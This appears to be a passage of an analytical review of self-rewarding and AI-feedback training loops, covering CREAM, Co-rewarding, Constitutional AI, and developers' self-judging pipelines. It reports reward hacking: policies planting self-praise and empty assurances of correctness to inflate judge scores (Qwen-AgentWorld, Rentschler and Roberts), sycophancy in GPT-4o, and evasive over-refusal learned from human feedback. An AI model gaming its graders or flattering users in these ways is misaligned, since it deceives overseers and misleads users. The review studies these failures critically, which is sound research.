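$$\tau_j=\frac{\text{pairs in the same order}-\text{pairs in the opposite order}}{N(N-1)/2}.$$

Averaging over $n$ prompts gives the consistency rate

$$C=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{\tau_j+1}{2},$$

which is the share of pairs that both models put in the same order. Five answers make ten pairs. If the models agree on eight of them, $\tau_j$ is 0.6 and the prompt contributes 0.8 to the average. Training then minimizes

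$$\mathcal{L}=C\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y^+,y^-)+(1-C)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y^-,y^+),$$

where $y^+$ is the answer that the current model ranks highest and $y^-$ the one it ranks lowest. The part weighted by $1-C$ treats the loser as the winner. For a single pair, the loss is lowest when the model's implied probability of preferring $y^+$ equals $C$. At $C=1$ this is ordinary DPO, which keeps pushing the two answers apart. At 0.8 the push stops once the model prefers the winner with 80% probability, and at 0.5 there is no push at all.

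Wang and colleagues describe CREAM as learning from the pairs on which the models agree. But their algorithm uses a single agreement value, $C$, for the whole round, so it lowers confidence in every label equally, whether or not the models disagree on that pair. It could even reverse the labels if $C$ falls below 0.5, and the theory behind the loss covers only weights between 0.5 and 1. $C$ was 0.39 in an ordinary self-rewarding loop on Llama 3, but 0.73 and then 0.92 in CREAM's own runs.

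The experiments used versions of Llama 3 and Llama 2 with about 7 billion parameters. The table gives average accuracy on five tests of science, everyday reasoning and arithmetic. Before the self-judged rounds, Llama 3 averaged 80.2% and Llama 2 averaged 49.4%.

| Training | Llama 3, one round | Llama 3, two rounds | Llama 2, one round | Llama 2, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-reward | 81.0% | 80.7% | 48.0% | 40.1% |
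| Self-reward with a penalty on change | 81.0% | 81.8% | 48.4% | 48.1% |
| CREAM | 81.7% | 83.4% | 48.8% | 50.5% |
| Outside reward model and known answers | 83.1% | 82.1% | 58.9% | 59.4% |

On Llama 2, ordinary self-rewarding lowered the model's score by nine points. CREAM avoided that loss and raised the score by one point, while training with outside labels raised it by ten. Consistency could keep the weaker model from learning its own mistakes but couldn't provide the correct answers. On Llama 3, CREAM finished ahead of training with outside labels, which had come close to CREAM's final score one round earlier and then declined.

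Much of the protection came from lower confidence alone. When Wang and colleagues replaced the measured $C$ with the best of several fixed values, Llama 3 reached 81.3% and Llama 2 reached 50.0% after two rounds. Measuring agreement therefore added about two points on Llama 3 and half a point on Llama 2. They also report that CREAM helped prevent decline in runs of up to five self-judged rounds.

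### Errors that successive models share

Two versions of a model can agree because both are right or because they share a bias. The CREAM experiments suggest that shared errors are common. Agreement between the last two Llama 3 models reached 92%, but the trained models ranked at most about 70% of labeled pairs correctly.

These figures come from different sets of pairs, but combining them shows why checking for disagreement would miss most errors. Suppose each model orders 70% of pairs correctly and the two disagree on 8%. Exactly one of them is right in each disagreement, so the current model is wrong and the earlier one right on 4% of pairs, and both are wrong on 26%. Checking for disagreement would therefore catch errors on only 4% of pairs, out of the 30% the current model gets wrong, and 28% of the pairs on which the models agreed would have the wrong label. If their errors were independent,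 they would agree on only 58% of pairs, and about 16% of those would be wrong.

Successive models are unlikely to make independent errors, because each is a lightly trained copy of the one before. Gentler training makes them more alike, which raises $C$ whether or not the labels have improved. Once the model stops changing, successive versions rank responses identically and CREAM becomes ordinary DPO. If every version scores flattery slightly too high, the rankings match and the preference for flattery gets full weight. Agreement between versions can detect noise and sudden change, but not a bias that was there from the start.

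Checking the labels with an outside model instead of the previous one should help, since an outside model's errors are more likely to differ from the current model's. Wang and colleagues tried this for one round, using an outside reward model to calculate $C$. Llama 2 reached 50.2%, compared with 48.8% with the previous model as the checker and 58.9% when the labels came from the outside source. Llama 3 did about equally well with either checker. The outside model affected training only through $C$, a single number that could lower trust in the labels but couldn't identify the wrong ones.

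### Losers from the past and winners from the future

*Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* attributes the early plateau to winning and losing answers becoming too similar. In an ordinary loop on Llama 3.1 8B, the gap between the scores GPT-4o-mini gave them shrank to a ninth of its original size over four rounds. The paper proposes taking the two answers from different stages of training.

In each round, the current model and the original model each write seven answers to every prompt, and the current model scores all 14. The current model's best answer becomes the winner, and the lowest-scoring of the 14 becomes the loser. DPO on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model, which writes seven more answers to each prompt. If the best of these outscores the winner, that answer replaces the winner. The current model then trains on the resulting pairs.

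Each round of this method trains two models, so the study compared two of its rounds with four ordinary rounds. GPT-4o graded the answers on AlpacaEval 2.

| Method, on Llama 3.1 8B | Rounds | Best length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loop | 4 | 19.9% |
| Losers from the original model | 4 | 25.7% |
| Losers from the original model, winners from the future one | 2 | 27.9% |

Most of the gain came from the old rejected responses. The full method also raised accuracy on TruthfulQA from 50.5% before the loop to 54.4%, while ordinary self-reward reached at most 51.9%. Its advantage on AlpacaEval was over 12 points on Qwen2.5 7B, three on Llama 3.1 70B and almost zero on Llama 3.2 3B.

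The original model is an outside anchor in a limited sense, because the loop can't alter it. It provides contrast but no information about quality, since the current model still does the scoring. Using a separate judge, AutoJ-13B, further improved both the ordinary loop and the temporal one, which suggests that better labels were still needed even with better contrast.

Using old answers as losers may also create a preference that the judge doesn't have. Suppose a harmless-looking trait has risen by accident from 30% of answers to 50%, and the judge is indifferent to it. In an ordinary loop, winners and losers show the trait equally often, so training on the pairs doesn't favor or discourage it. If the winners come from the current model and the losers from the original, the trait appears only in the winner in 35% of pairs and only in the loser in 15%. DPO would then strengthen it. The DPO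 runs by Roe and colleagues used a similar contrast between the latest and original models, and some traits rose to their maximum. The temporal method uses an old answer as the loser only when it scores lowest, which may weaken the effect, but the study didn't measure any traits. Old answers can also restart a change that had stopped, as the base model's answers did in the gambling project.

### Rephrased questions and a slow teacher

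*Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested two ways to keep majority voting from collapsing into one answer for every problem. In one, Qwen3-32B rephrases each question without changing its meaning, and the smaller model in training answers each version eight times. The majority answer to each version then serves as the label for the other.

This version stayed stable during training on MATH but collapsed on DAPO, the harder collection. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the questions in MATH allow more varied rephrasing. A more important weakness may be that a model that ignores the question and always answers 0 will also answer 0 to every rephrased version, so its two majority answers agree. Rephrasing can only expose answers that depend on the wording. The larger model provides some outside help, but only with the questions.

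The other version takes its labels from a *teacher*, a copy of the model that changes slowly. The teacher's weights $\tilde\theta$ are a running average of the weights $\theta$ of the model in training:

$$\tilde\theta_k=\alpha_k\,\tilde\theta_{k-1}+(1-\alpha_k)\,\theta_k.$$

At the start $\alpha_k$ is about 0.99, so each step moves the teacher 1% of the way towards the current model. By the end $\alpha_k$ is about 0.9999, so each step moves the teacher only 0.01% of the way. The teacher answers each question eight times, and its majority answer becomes the label.

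The next table shows accuracy on two competition tests after Qwen3-8B-Base trained on DAPO.

| Source of labels | AMC | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Current model's majority | 50.0% | 11.3% |
| Majority on the rephrased question | 51.2% | 11.9% |
| Frozen teacher | 51.7% | 15.9% |
| Slow teacher | 54.4% | 16.4% |
| Slow teacher and rephrased questions | 53.8% | 17.7% |
| True answers | 61.8% | 24.6% |

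Label accuracy explains much of the pattern. The current model's labels improved briefly and then became almost entirely wrong. The frozen teacher's labels stayed about as accurate as at the start, while the slow teacher's kept improving. A frozen teacher doesn't pick up new errors, but it can't benefit from what the model learns, so a slow teacher seems to be the better compromise on these problems.

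The slow teacher remained stable on every training set the team reports, but their plots for DAPO cover only about 300 steps. If the model settled on a wrong answer, a teacher that moves 1% of the way toward the model each step would cover half the distance in 69 steps, and one that moves 0.01% would take almost 7,000. The method could therefore delay a collapse until well after the experiment ends. With their steadiest settings for ordinary voting, He and colleagues saw collapse only after about 1,000 steps.

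A stable reward also didn't preserve other abilities. Before training on MATH, Llama 3.2 3B Instruct scored 57.3% on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows explicit instructions. After training, it scored between 46.4% and 49.9% with the versions of Co-rewarding, and 47.5% with true answers. As with the refusals lost in Absolute Zero, an accurate reward for one task didn't protect behaviour outside it.

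### Known answers in a small share of prompts

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, tested how much outside information a self-judge needs. Their model, Qwen3-4B-Base, solves a school mathematics problem, then reads its own solution together with the question "Is the answer correct?" The reward is the logarithm of the probability it gives to "Yes":

$$r(x,y)=\log p(\text{Yes}\mid x,y).$$

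The model uses the same weights to write responses and to judge them, so every update changes how it does both. Unlike Meta-Rewarding, this method has no second judge to check the judgements.

At first this worked almost as well as training on true answers. Over six runs, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, rose from about 30% to more than 90%. When the researchers continued training far beyond that point, the reward kept rising but accuracy fell sharply. The solutions filled up with empty assurances that the answer was the only logical one, or repeated the final answer many times. The researchers compare the judge's acceptance of these solutions to people's tendency to agree with statements in a questionnaire.

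They next averaged the rewards from four judges: the model itself and frozen versions of Llama 3.2, SmolLM3 and Mistral Nemo. The reward became smoother, but accuracy collapsed in much the same way. Models from different companies are more independent than two versions of one model, yet the policy still found solutions that most of them wrongly accepted. Agreement among judges is therefore weak protection when the policy is trained to satisfy all of them.

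It worked much better to show the judge the correct answers to a fraction of the training problems before it assessed the solutions. Accuracy stayed stable through the extended run when the judge had answers for 10% of the prompts, and it declined slightly but didn't collapse when the judge had answers for 1%.

The logarithm in the reward may explain why one prompt in a hundred can have such an effect, because it heavily penalizes a confident "No". To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose empty assurances raise the probability of "Yes" from 0.90 to 0.99 on an ordinary prompt, which increases the reward by about 0.1. A judge that can see the correct answer might give "Yes" a probability of 0.001 for a wrong solution and 0.99 for a right one, a difference in reward of about 6.9. If one prompt in a hundred has such a check, that difference averages about 0.07 per prompt, nearly as much as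 the gain from the assurances. With checks on 10% of prompts, it averages 0.69. A reward that counted only "Yes" or "No" might need more known answers.

The wording of the judge's question also changed what the model learned. In another experiment, Rentschler and Roberts gave the model the true answer with each training problem, then a random answer with each test problem. Models trained for correctness tended to justify whatever answer they were given, whether the reward came from the answer key or from the self-judge. A model rewarded when its solution led logically from the question to the answer scored over 80%. Training with true labels had reinforced the wrong habit because the reward depended only on the final answer, which the model could copy.

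They also tested faithfulness to a supplied text even when it contradicts common knowledge, a disposition that is closer to a value. One model trained on reading questions with an answer key, and another used the same key plus its own judgement of whether the text supported each answer. On 300 questions from FaithEval, a test with deliberately false passages, accuracy was 61.8% with the key alone and 70.4% with the added judgement. Neither model had trained on that test. Accuracy on ordinary reading questions fell from 62.1% to 57.0%, mostly because of one dataset. This is modest evidence that a self-judge can strengthen a chosen disposition, at least when combined with an outside reward.

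### A small world with a known standard

*A Tiny, Exact Lab for Judge-Policy Self-Play* (Sarr, 2026) describes a toy world small enough to check every possible answer, which is impossible with a language model. An answer is a sequence of four symbols from an alphabet of eight, so there are 4,096 answers, each with a fixed true quality. One small neural network, the policy, writes the sequences, and another, the judge, scores them. The judge starts out partly correct and then trains on what the policy produces. The toy contains no language, so its results illustrate how such a loop can behave but aren't evidence about language models.

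The table gives averages at the end of training. Alignment is the rank correlation between the judge's scores and true quality, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Condition | True quality | Judge's alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Judge changes with the policy | 1.59 | 0.45 |
| Frozen judge | 1.61 | 0.72 |
| Average of several judges | 1.75 | 0.48 |
| Judge reset at intervals | 1.77 | 0.72 |
| Judge updated once per 10 policy updates | 1.91 | 0.67 |
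| Slower judge, plus correction from true labels | 1.98 | 0.72 |
| Judge anchored to true quality, 10% setting | 2.21 | 0.99 |

In the unaltered loop, quality rose in the first round and then hardly changed, while the judge's estimate of it kept rising. The policy soon wrote almost the same sequence every time. Freezing the judge kept its alignment high but barely helped the policy. Slower updates gave the policy more time to explore before its answers narrowed. Four conditions ended with about the same judge alignment, but quality ranged from 1.61 to 1.98, so the final judge's alignment doesn't by itself explain the results.

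Averaging several judges raised mean quality, mainly by avoiding a very poor run like the one among the five baseline runs. The highest quality any run reached stayed about the same. Sarr tried several settings for most remedies and reports the best, which favours the remedies over the baseline.

Sarr's "meta-correction" checks the judge against the true quality of a held-out 5% of sequences. The name is misleading because Sarr presents the method as a toy version of Meta-Rewarding, in which the model checks its own judgements without any labels. The gain from 1.91 to 1.98 is therefore evidence for using outside information, like the known answers in Rentschler and Roberts, and doesn't support having a model judge its own judgements unaided.

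### Later failure or a higher ceiling

A remedy can delay a training loop's failure without improving the best model the loop produces. The table therefore compares the best results reported for each training method on language models.

| Change and measure | Ordinary loop | Changed loop | Labels from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-judge, win rate | 35.5% | 39.4% | 24.6%, after one round |
| CREAM on Llama 3, accuracy | 81.0% | 83.4% | 83.1% |
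| CREAM on Llama 2, accuracy | 48.0% | 50.5% | 59.4% |
| Past losers and future winners, win rate | 19.9% | 27.9% | higher with AutoJ-13B |
| Slow teacher, accuracy on AMC | 50.0% | 54.4% | 61.8% |

Every change in these experiments let the model improve further than the ordinary loop did, so part of that loop's limit comes from how it uses the judge's knowledge. The evidence is weakest for the meta-judge and strongest for taking rejected answers from earlier versions of the model, because that gain was large and appeared on several models. Outside labels usually did better than these changes, with the largest advantage on Llama 2, the weakest model in the table. Changes that add no outside information seem to work best when the model already ranks answers fairly well.

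In Rentschler and Roberts's experiment, known answers prevented the later fall. The unaided loop's peak already matched the result with an answer key, so there was little room to improve on it. A slow teacher and lower confidence in the labels also hold off a fall, but they do so by limiting how fast errors build up. Without a source of correction, a bias that every version shares can still accumulate, and runs of a few rounds or a few hundred steps are too short to rule this out.

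Raising the ceiling could be harmful for values, because a loop that learns more efficiently from its judge also learns the judge's bad preferences more efficiently. If the judge slightly favours flattery, clearer contrast between winning and losing responses could make the model more flattering, while a slow teacher would keep the preference steady. Known answers could counter this only if they covered the value in question. For example, people could label a small share of prompts on which candour and flattery conflict, and the judge could be shown those labels, as it was shown correct answers in the mathematics experiment. None of these studies tried this, so it is unknown whether 1% or 10% would be enough when the labellers disagree.

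## AI feedback from written principles in developers' own training

A few known answers can stabilise a self-judging loop in mathematics, but there are no such answers for tact and candour. Developers often give the judge written principles instead, such as "choose the less harmful response". Writing a principle costs far less than collecting thousands of human labels. Training can't alter the principle's wording, but it can change how a model applies it, because the model has to interpret the principle each time it compares two answers.

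### How Constitutional AI works

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) tried to make an assistant harmless without asking people which answers were harmful. They started with a "helpful-only" assistant that had learned from human feedback to follow instructions, including harmful ones. Their largest model had 52 billion parameters.

1. The assistant answers a prompt that invites harm, such as a request for help with breaking into a neighbour's wifi.
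2. It criticises its answer in the light of a principle drawn at random from a list of 16, then rewrites the answer. It does this four times for each prompt, with a new draw each time.
3. A pretrained model, which has not yet learned to act as an assistant, trains on the rewritten answers and on ordinary helpful ones.
4. The resulting model writes two answers to each harmful prompt.
5. A *feedback model* reads both answers together with one of 16 principles written for this stage, and indicates which answer fits it better.
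6. A reward model learns from these choices and from human comparisons of helpfulness.
7. Reinforcement learning trains the model from step 3 to score highly with the reward model.

The feedback model was usually a plain pretrained model, not the policy. The finished assistant never judged answers for a successor, so the original experiment covers only the first round of a possible loop and can't show what further rounds would do.

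The feedback model's choice is a probability. If it gives option A a probability of 0.6 and option B 0.2, the label for A is $q = 0.6/(0.6+0.2) = 0.75$. A reward model that fits this label exactly, under the Bradley–Terry formula, separates the two answers by

$$r_A - r_B = \log\frac{q}{1-q},$$

which is about 1.1 here. When the feedback model reasoned in writing before it chose, it usually committed itself to one option, and the labels came out close to 0 or 1. A label of 0.99 gives a gap of 4.6. Bai and colleagues found that models trained on such labels gave more extreme responses, so they forced every label into the range from 40% to 60%, which limits the gap to about 0.4. This works much like the reduced confidence in CREAM. The behaviour of the final model therefore depended partly on a numerical setting that appears nowhere in the principles.

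### What the text fixes and what the model supplies

The wording of the principles, the worked examples in the prompts and the human labels for helpfulness stayed fixed. The models criticized answers, rewrote them and chose between them. People wrote only about 6% of the harmful prompts used in reinforcement learning, and models wrote the rest. Bai and colleagues describe their reward model as a distillation of "LM interpretations of a set of principles", which is more accurate than calling it a distillation of the principles themselves.

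Under one principle, the judge picks the response that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give. For the friend with the weak business plan, the judge could favour the long, warm answer for its politeness or the three blunt sentences for their honesty. The principle doesn't rank the four adjectives, so the judge has to. A pretrained judge's ranking comes from the human writing it was trained on, so human opinion about harm still influences the results even though the method uses no human labels for it.

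Several results suggest that the models relied more on a general idea of harm than on the details of the written principles. Using more principles made the rewritten answers more varied but hardly changed how harmless they were. The criticisms were often inaccurate or exaggerated, yet the answers rewritten after them were usually less harmful. In the largest models, leaving out the criticism made no noticeable difference. This evidence is limited because many of the 16 principles had nearly the same meaning.

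Different models can also apply the same instructions very differently. *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?* (2025) tested self-criticism on small open models after "abliteration", a procedure that removes much of a model's tendency to refuse. Two models built on Llama reduced harm the most. Gemma-2 and Qwen-2.5 improved little, mainly because they failed to identify the harm when they criticised their answers. Llama-3.1 often identified it but added a warning and left the harmful content in place. All the models still scored fairly well on SafetyBench, a test of safety knowledge, so a good score did not guarantee that a model would apply that knowledge to its own text. However, abliteration had lowered Gemma's and Qwen's scores on other tests more, which may explain part of the difference.

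A frozen judge applies a fixed constitution the same way throughout training. If the judge trains along with the policy, the way it applies the constitution can change even if the text does not, so comparing versions of the text would not reveal the change. To detect it, a developer would have to keep a set of answer pairs from the start and have each new version of the judge choose between them again.

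### AI feedback compared with human feedback

To compare AI feedback with human feedback, Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers talk to two models at once and choose the better reply at each turn. Across more than 18,000 choices, models trained on AI feedback were less harmful than those trained on human feedback and similarly helpful. The models trained on AI feedback rarely evaded a question and usually explained why they objected.

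The test favoured the models trained on AI feedback, though. The crowdworkers who graded the replies were told to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless ones. The human labels used for training were collected earlier, when workers only had to pick the more harmless reply and often rewarded evasion. The model trained on human feedback had therefore learned a different standard from the one used to grade it. A fairer comparison would have used new human training labels, collected under the new instructions.

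Late in training, crowdworkers' preference for the human-feedback model on harmlessness fell, probably because the model was becoming more evasive. But it kept becoming less harmful on a second measure, in which a language model predicted how harmful people would find each conversation on a scale from 0 to 4. Whether the model's harmlessness improved or declined therefore depends on whether a refusal to engage counts against it.

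The rewriting stage provides better evidence of self-correction. Each successive revision scored higher for harmlessness but lower for helpfulness, according to reward models trained only on human feedback. Most of the visible improvement came in the first revision. Bai and colleagues warn that such scores become less reliable as they rise, so the later gains may be smaller than they look.

With too much reinforcement learning, the model became harsh towards people who asked harmful questions, or added stock reassurance such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". It had exploited weaknesses in the reward model, whose standard hadn't changed because it was frozen. One remedy was to rewrite the principles to discourage accusatory answers. This correction depended on people reading the answers, disliking them and changing the text. In a loop without those readers, nothing would have prompted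 the change.

### A small model that repeated itself

Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, repeated the procedure with Llama 3 8B. In the first stage, which was self-judged, the model criticised and rewrote its own answers to harmful questions, then trained on about 10,000 of the results. In the second stage, GPT-4o instead judged pairs of the model's answers, and the model was then trained with DPO on 5,000 of those choices.

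| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests that succeeded | 71% | 42% |
| Quality of the first reply in a conversation, out of 10 | 6.84 | 6.63 |
| Quality of the second reply, out of 10 | 5.28 | 4.28 |

The trained model also began repeating the same polite closing lines at the end of its answers. Zhang traced this to the rewritten answers, many of which contained strings of repeated emojis. The model had apparently learned to repeat emojis and then started repeating whole sentences. The drop in quality was almost five times as large in the second reply as in the first. That would fit a model that gets stuck repeating itself as a conversation continues, though refusals could also have lowered the score.

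The principles concerned toxicity and bias, so an answer full of emojis broke none of them. The first stage did not reject poor text, and the judge in the second stage had instructions to look for harm. Written principles screen answers only for the qualities they mention, so the answers' other traits enter training unchecked.

Zhang concludes that the ability to self-improve emerges only in large models. One collapsed model of one size can't establish that, especially since the original experiment used different data, a different judge and a different training algorithm. Removing the emojis and training again would directly test the explanation, but Zhang leaves such cleaning to future work.

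### Who judges whom in later models

Developers have since used judges more closely related to the model being trained. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, used code and mathematics checkers where it could. For more general tasks, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), it followed the constitutional approach and used votes by DeepSeek-V3 itself as feedback. The company credits the votes with a significant improvement in subjective evaluations.

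Majority voting cancels random errors in a judge's verdicts but strengthens consistent ones. Suppose a model repeatedly shown the same two answers picks the warmer one 60% of the time. The majority of five independent votes will pick it 68% of the time. If the reward is instead the share of votes each answer receives, the warmer answer's average share stays at 60%.

Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2, released in July 2025, partly on the model's own judgments. K2 wrote several answers to an open-ended prompt, then acted as a critic and compared them in pairs against written rubrics. The critic first learned to judge from existing preference data. During reinforcement learning, it continued to train on tasks with checkable results so that its standards kept up with the policy as it improved. It had to apply a few mandatory rules but could weigh the other rubrics against its own priors.

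The checkable tasks act as an outside anchor, like the known answers in the experiment by Rentschler and Roberts, but they anchor a different kind of judgement. A critic that learns to recognise working code may well become better at noticing contradictions or ignored instructions in an essay, but working code contains no information about how much to praise a nervous beginner. Moonshot presents the transfer from checkable to subjective tasks as a benefit of the design. K2 ranked fifth in July 2025 on a public leaderboard based on blind user votes, but that rank doesn't isolate the critic's effect from that of the rest of its training.

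*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the closest combination of the two roles. For tasks that are hard to check, the company replaced the separate reward model, which outputs a number, with the network being trained. This network also judges answers by reasoning about each one against a rubric, and it learns both jobs through reinforcement learning. DeepSeek says this arrangement produces "highly robust scoring" and needs only a small, varied set of human annotations. Its description of the step does not give the size of that set or compare the method with a frozen judge.

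DeepSeek first trains several specialist models in this way, each for one domain. A final model then learns from them by on-policy distillation, in which it writes its own answers and the specialists indicate how to change them. If a specialist's judge was biased towards confident answers, for example, the final model could plausibly learn to give them without being exposed to that judge, though DeepSeek has not reported this.

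In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, a long document that explains Claude's values and the reasons for them. Anthropic stated that Claude uses the constitution to write training conversations and rank possible responses, and that this material can help train later versions. A new version may therefore learn its predecessor's interpretation of the constitution as well as the constitution itself. The announcement didn't specify how much weight the rankings carry or how often people check them.

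The next table separates what the developers state from what a reader has to infer.

| Model | Stated by the developer | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Its own votes provide feedback on general tasks | The votes reflect a stable standard |
| Kimi K2 | The model ranks its own answers, and checkable tasks keep training the critic | Skill in checking results improves judgements of tone and candour |
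| DeepSeek-V4 | The policy is also the judge, and both roles train together | A few human annotations keep the judge's standard in place |
| Claude | Claude's rankings under the constitution can train later versions | Later versions inherit an earlier model's reading |

Some newer methods let the written criteria change too. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes EvoRubrics, which trains the policy together with a model that writes the rubrics, and two methods that alternate between training the rubric writer and training the judge that applies the rubrics. In Baichuan M2, a medical model, a generator also writes rubrics, but medical records and conversations limit what the rubrics can reward. Chen and colleagues consider the most important distinction in the field to be between bounded self-refinement, which works towards a fixed outside standard,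 and open-ended self-improvement, which also changes the standard. They found few systems that rewrite their own definition of "better" without human review. People can check whether a model still follows a fixed constitution by returning to the original text, but if the rubrics evolve as well, someone has to preserve the original ones to make that check possible.

### Answers that praised themselves

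*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes the most specific failure that a developer has disclosed. The model simulates a computer environment by predicting what a real terminal, website or phone would display after a given command. During reinforcement learning, a language model scores each prediction from 1 to 5 on format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and quality.

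The policy learned to insert praise into its predictions. For example, it would have a simulated program report that an operation had succeeded "with all fields correctly populated", or repeat key terms from the judge's instructions. Scores rose, but the simulation was no more accurate. The team doesn't say that the judge was the same model as the policy, so this is evidence about model judges in general. A judge with the same weights as the policy might have been easier or harder to fool.

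The Qwen team took three measures against it. For some of the data, a program checks the prediction and returns only right or wrong. When content has a single correct value, the judge must grade it by exact match, so praise there doesn't raise the score. The judge also sees only the marked prediction, so the policy's reasoning can't influence it.

The team combined the judge's score and the program's result at a ratio of nine to one. The judge's reward runs from 5 to 25, and the program's is either 0 or 25. If the ratio weights the two rewards for each checked answer, failing the program's check lowers the combined reward by 2.5 points. Praise that raised each of the judge's five scores by 0.6 would add 2.7 points, so an answer that contained it and failed the check would still score higher than the same answer without it that passed. In that case, the program's check alone is too weak to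 stop large score inflation, and the other two measures probably matter a good deal. The team reports that the combined reward converged stably.

Training also depended on what the team asked the judge to do. When the judge had to decide whether a prediction could have come from a real environment, training made almost no progress because it often rejected nearly perfect predictions. When it had to decide which of two predictions was closer to the real output, its choices became unstable whenever both were plausible. Having the judge score each quality separately gave the policy a more consistent signal.

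Moonshot had taken precautions against similar behaviour in Kimi K2. One of its rules forbids any sentence that explains why the answer is good, and another forbids opening with a compliment to the user. A further check looks for answers that falsely claim to have followed an instruction. Rentschler and Roberts saw the same tendency in mathematics, where solutions came to include many assurances that they were correct. Self-praise seems to be one of the first behaviours a policy learns when a language model grades it, and developers can explicitly forbid it once they know about it.

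Moonshot warns that its rubrics may favour confident answers even when a question is uncertain, because they reward a single clear recommendation and discourage phrases such as "I might be wrong". K2 may therefore sometimes overstate its certainty as a side effect of the effort to remove flattery. The two rules that Moonshot lists concern praise and justification, not hedging, so either the list is incomplete or the critic applies the rules more broadly than they are written.

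### When users' ratings rewarded flattery

Outside information can also cause faults. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. The company later explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

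The covariance rule for small training steps shows how a modest addition could do this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that flattery has a covariance of −0.03 with the main reward and +0.05 with users' ratings. If the ratings have half the weight of the main reward, the total is −0.005 and flattery slowly declines. If the ratings instead have 0.7 of the main reward's weight, with both signals unchanged, the total is +0.005 and flattery grows.

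OpenAI's automated tests and a trial with users had both looked favourable. Some experienced testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company's pre-release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy, and it released the model. The users' ratings were an outside anchor because the model couldn't rewrite them, but they recorded whether people liked an answer at the time rather than whether it served them well. A frozen judge instructed to penalise flattery might have been a better guide than the ratings of millions of users.

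OpenAI said the likely cause was a combination of several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, so the episode doesn't prove that the ratings alone caused the fault.

### Comparing one released model with the next

Successive released models could be treated as a long series of training rounds, with the same value measured in each. OpenAI published a short comparison of two such models in August 2025. In its tests, about 14.5% of GPT-4o's replies were sycophantic, compared with less than 6% of GPT-5's. This suggests that a developer can reduce an unwanted tendency between generations. But OpenAI had used sycophancy scores as a reward when training GPT-5, so the figure partly measures success at a training target. An independent test, with human raters or a judge not used in training, would better show whether the model had become more candid or had only learned to avoid replies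 that would be scored as flattery.

Comparisons over longer periods are difficult because the way models are rated tends to change. Bai and colleagues found a much smaller difference in harmlessness between their helpful-only model and their model trained on human feedback than the same laboratory had found a few months earlier. They attributed this mainly to the new instructions about evasive answers, though they had also hired crowdworkers from a different company. Anyone comparing the two sets of ratings directly could therefore have thought the models had changed when the difference came from the raters.

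A developer could distinguish a change in the policy from a change in the judging standard by keeping old models available and having each version judge every version's answers, including its own. Three releases would give nine combinations of judge and answers. If all three judges rate the newest answers as more flattering, the policy has probably changed. If the newest judge scores flattery higher than the older judges do in every version's answers, the standard has changed. The three judges might share a bias that comparing them would not reveal, so the developer would also need some human ratings.

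Even a reliable difference between two releases would not show that self-judging caused it, because a new model usually also has new training data, a new architecture and new algorithms. DeepSeek-V4, for example, was trained on more than 32 trillion tokens of text, used a redesigned attention mechanism, and replaced a mixed stage of reinforcement learning with distillation from specialist models. If it were more or less candid than its predecessor, the new judge would be only one of many possible reasons. Isolating the judge's effect would require a second training run that differed only in the judge, which would be very expensive at this scale.

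Public evidence also depends on what companies choose to disclose. Chen and colleagues call this a censoring effect and note that it is strongest for the most advanced systems. Qwen's account of self-praise includes the measures that dealt with it, and OpenAI explained the GPT-4o update after users had already noticed the fault. A slow change in values would probably go unreported if no user complained about it and no one inside the company measured it.
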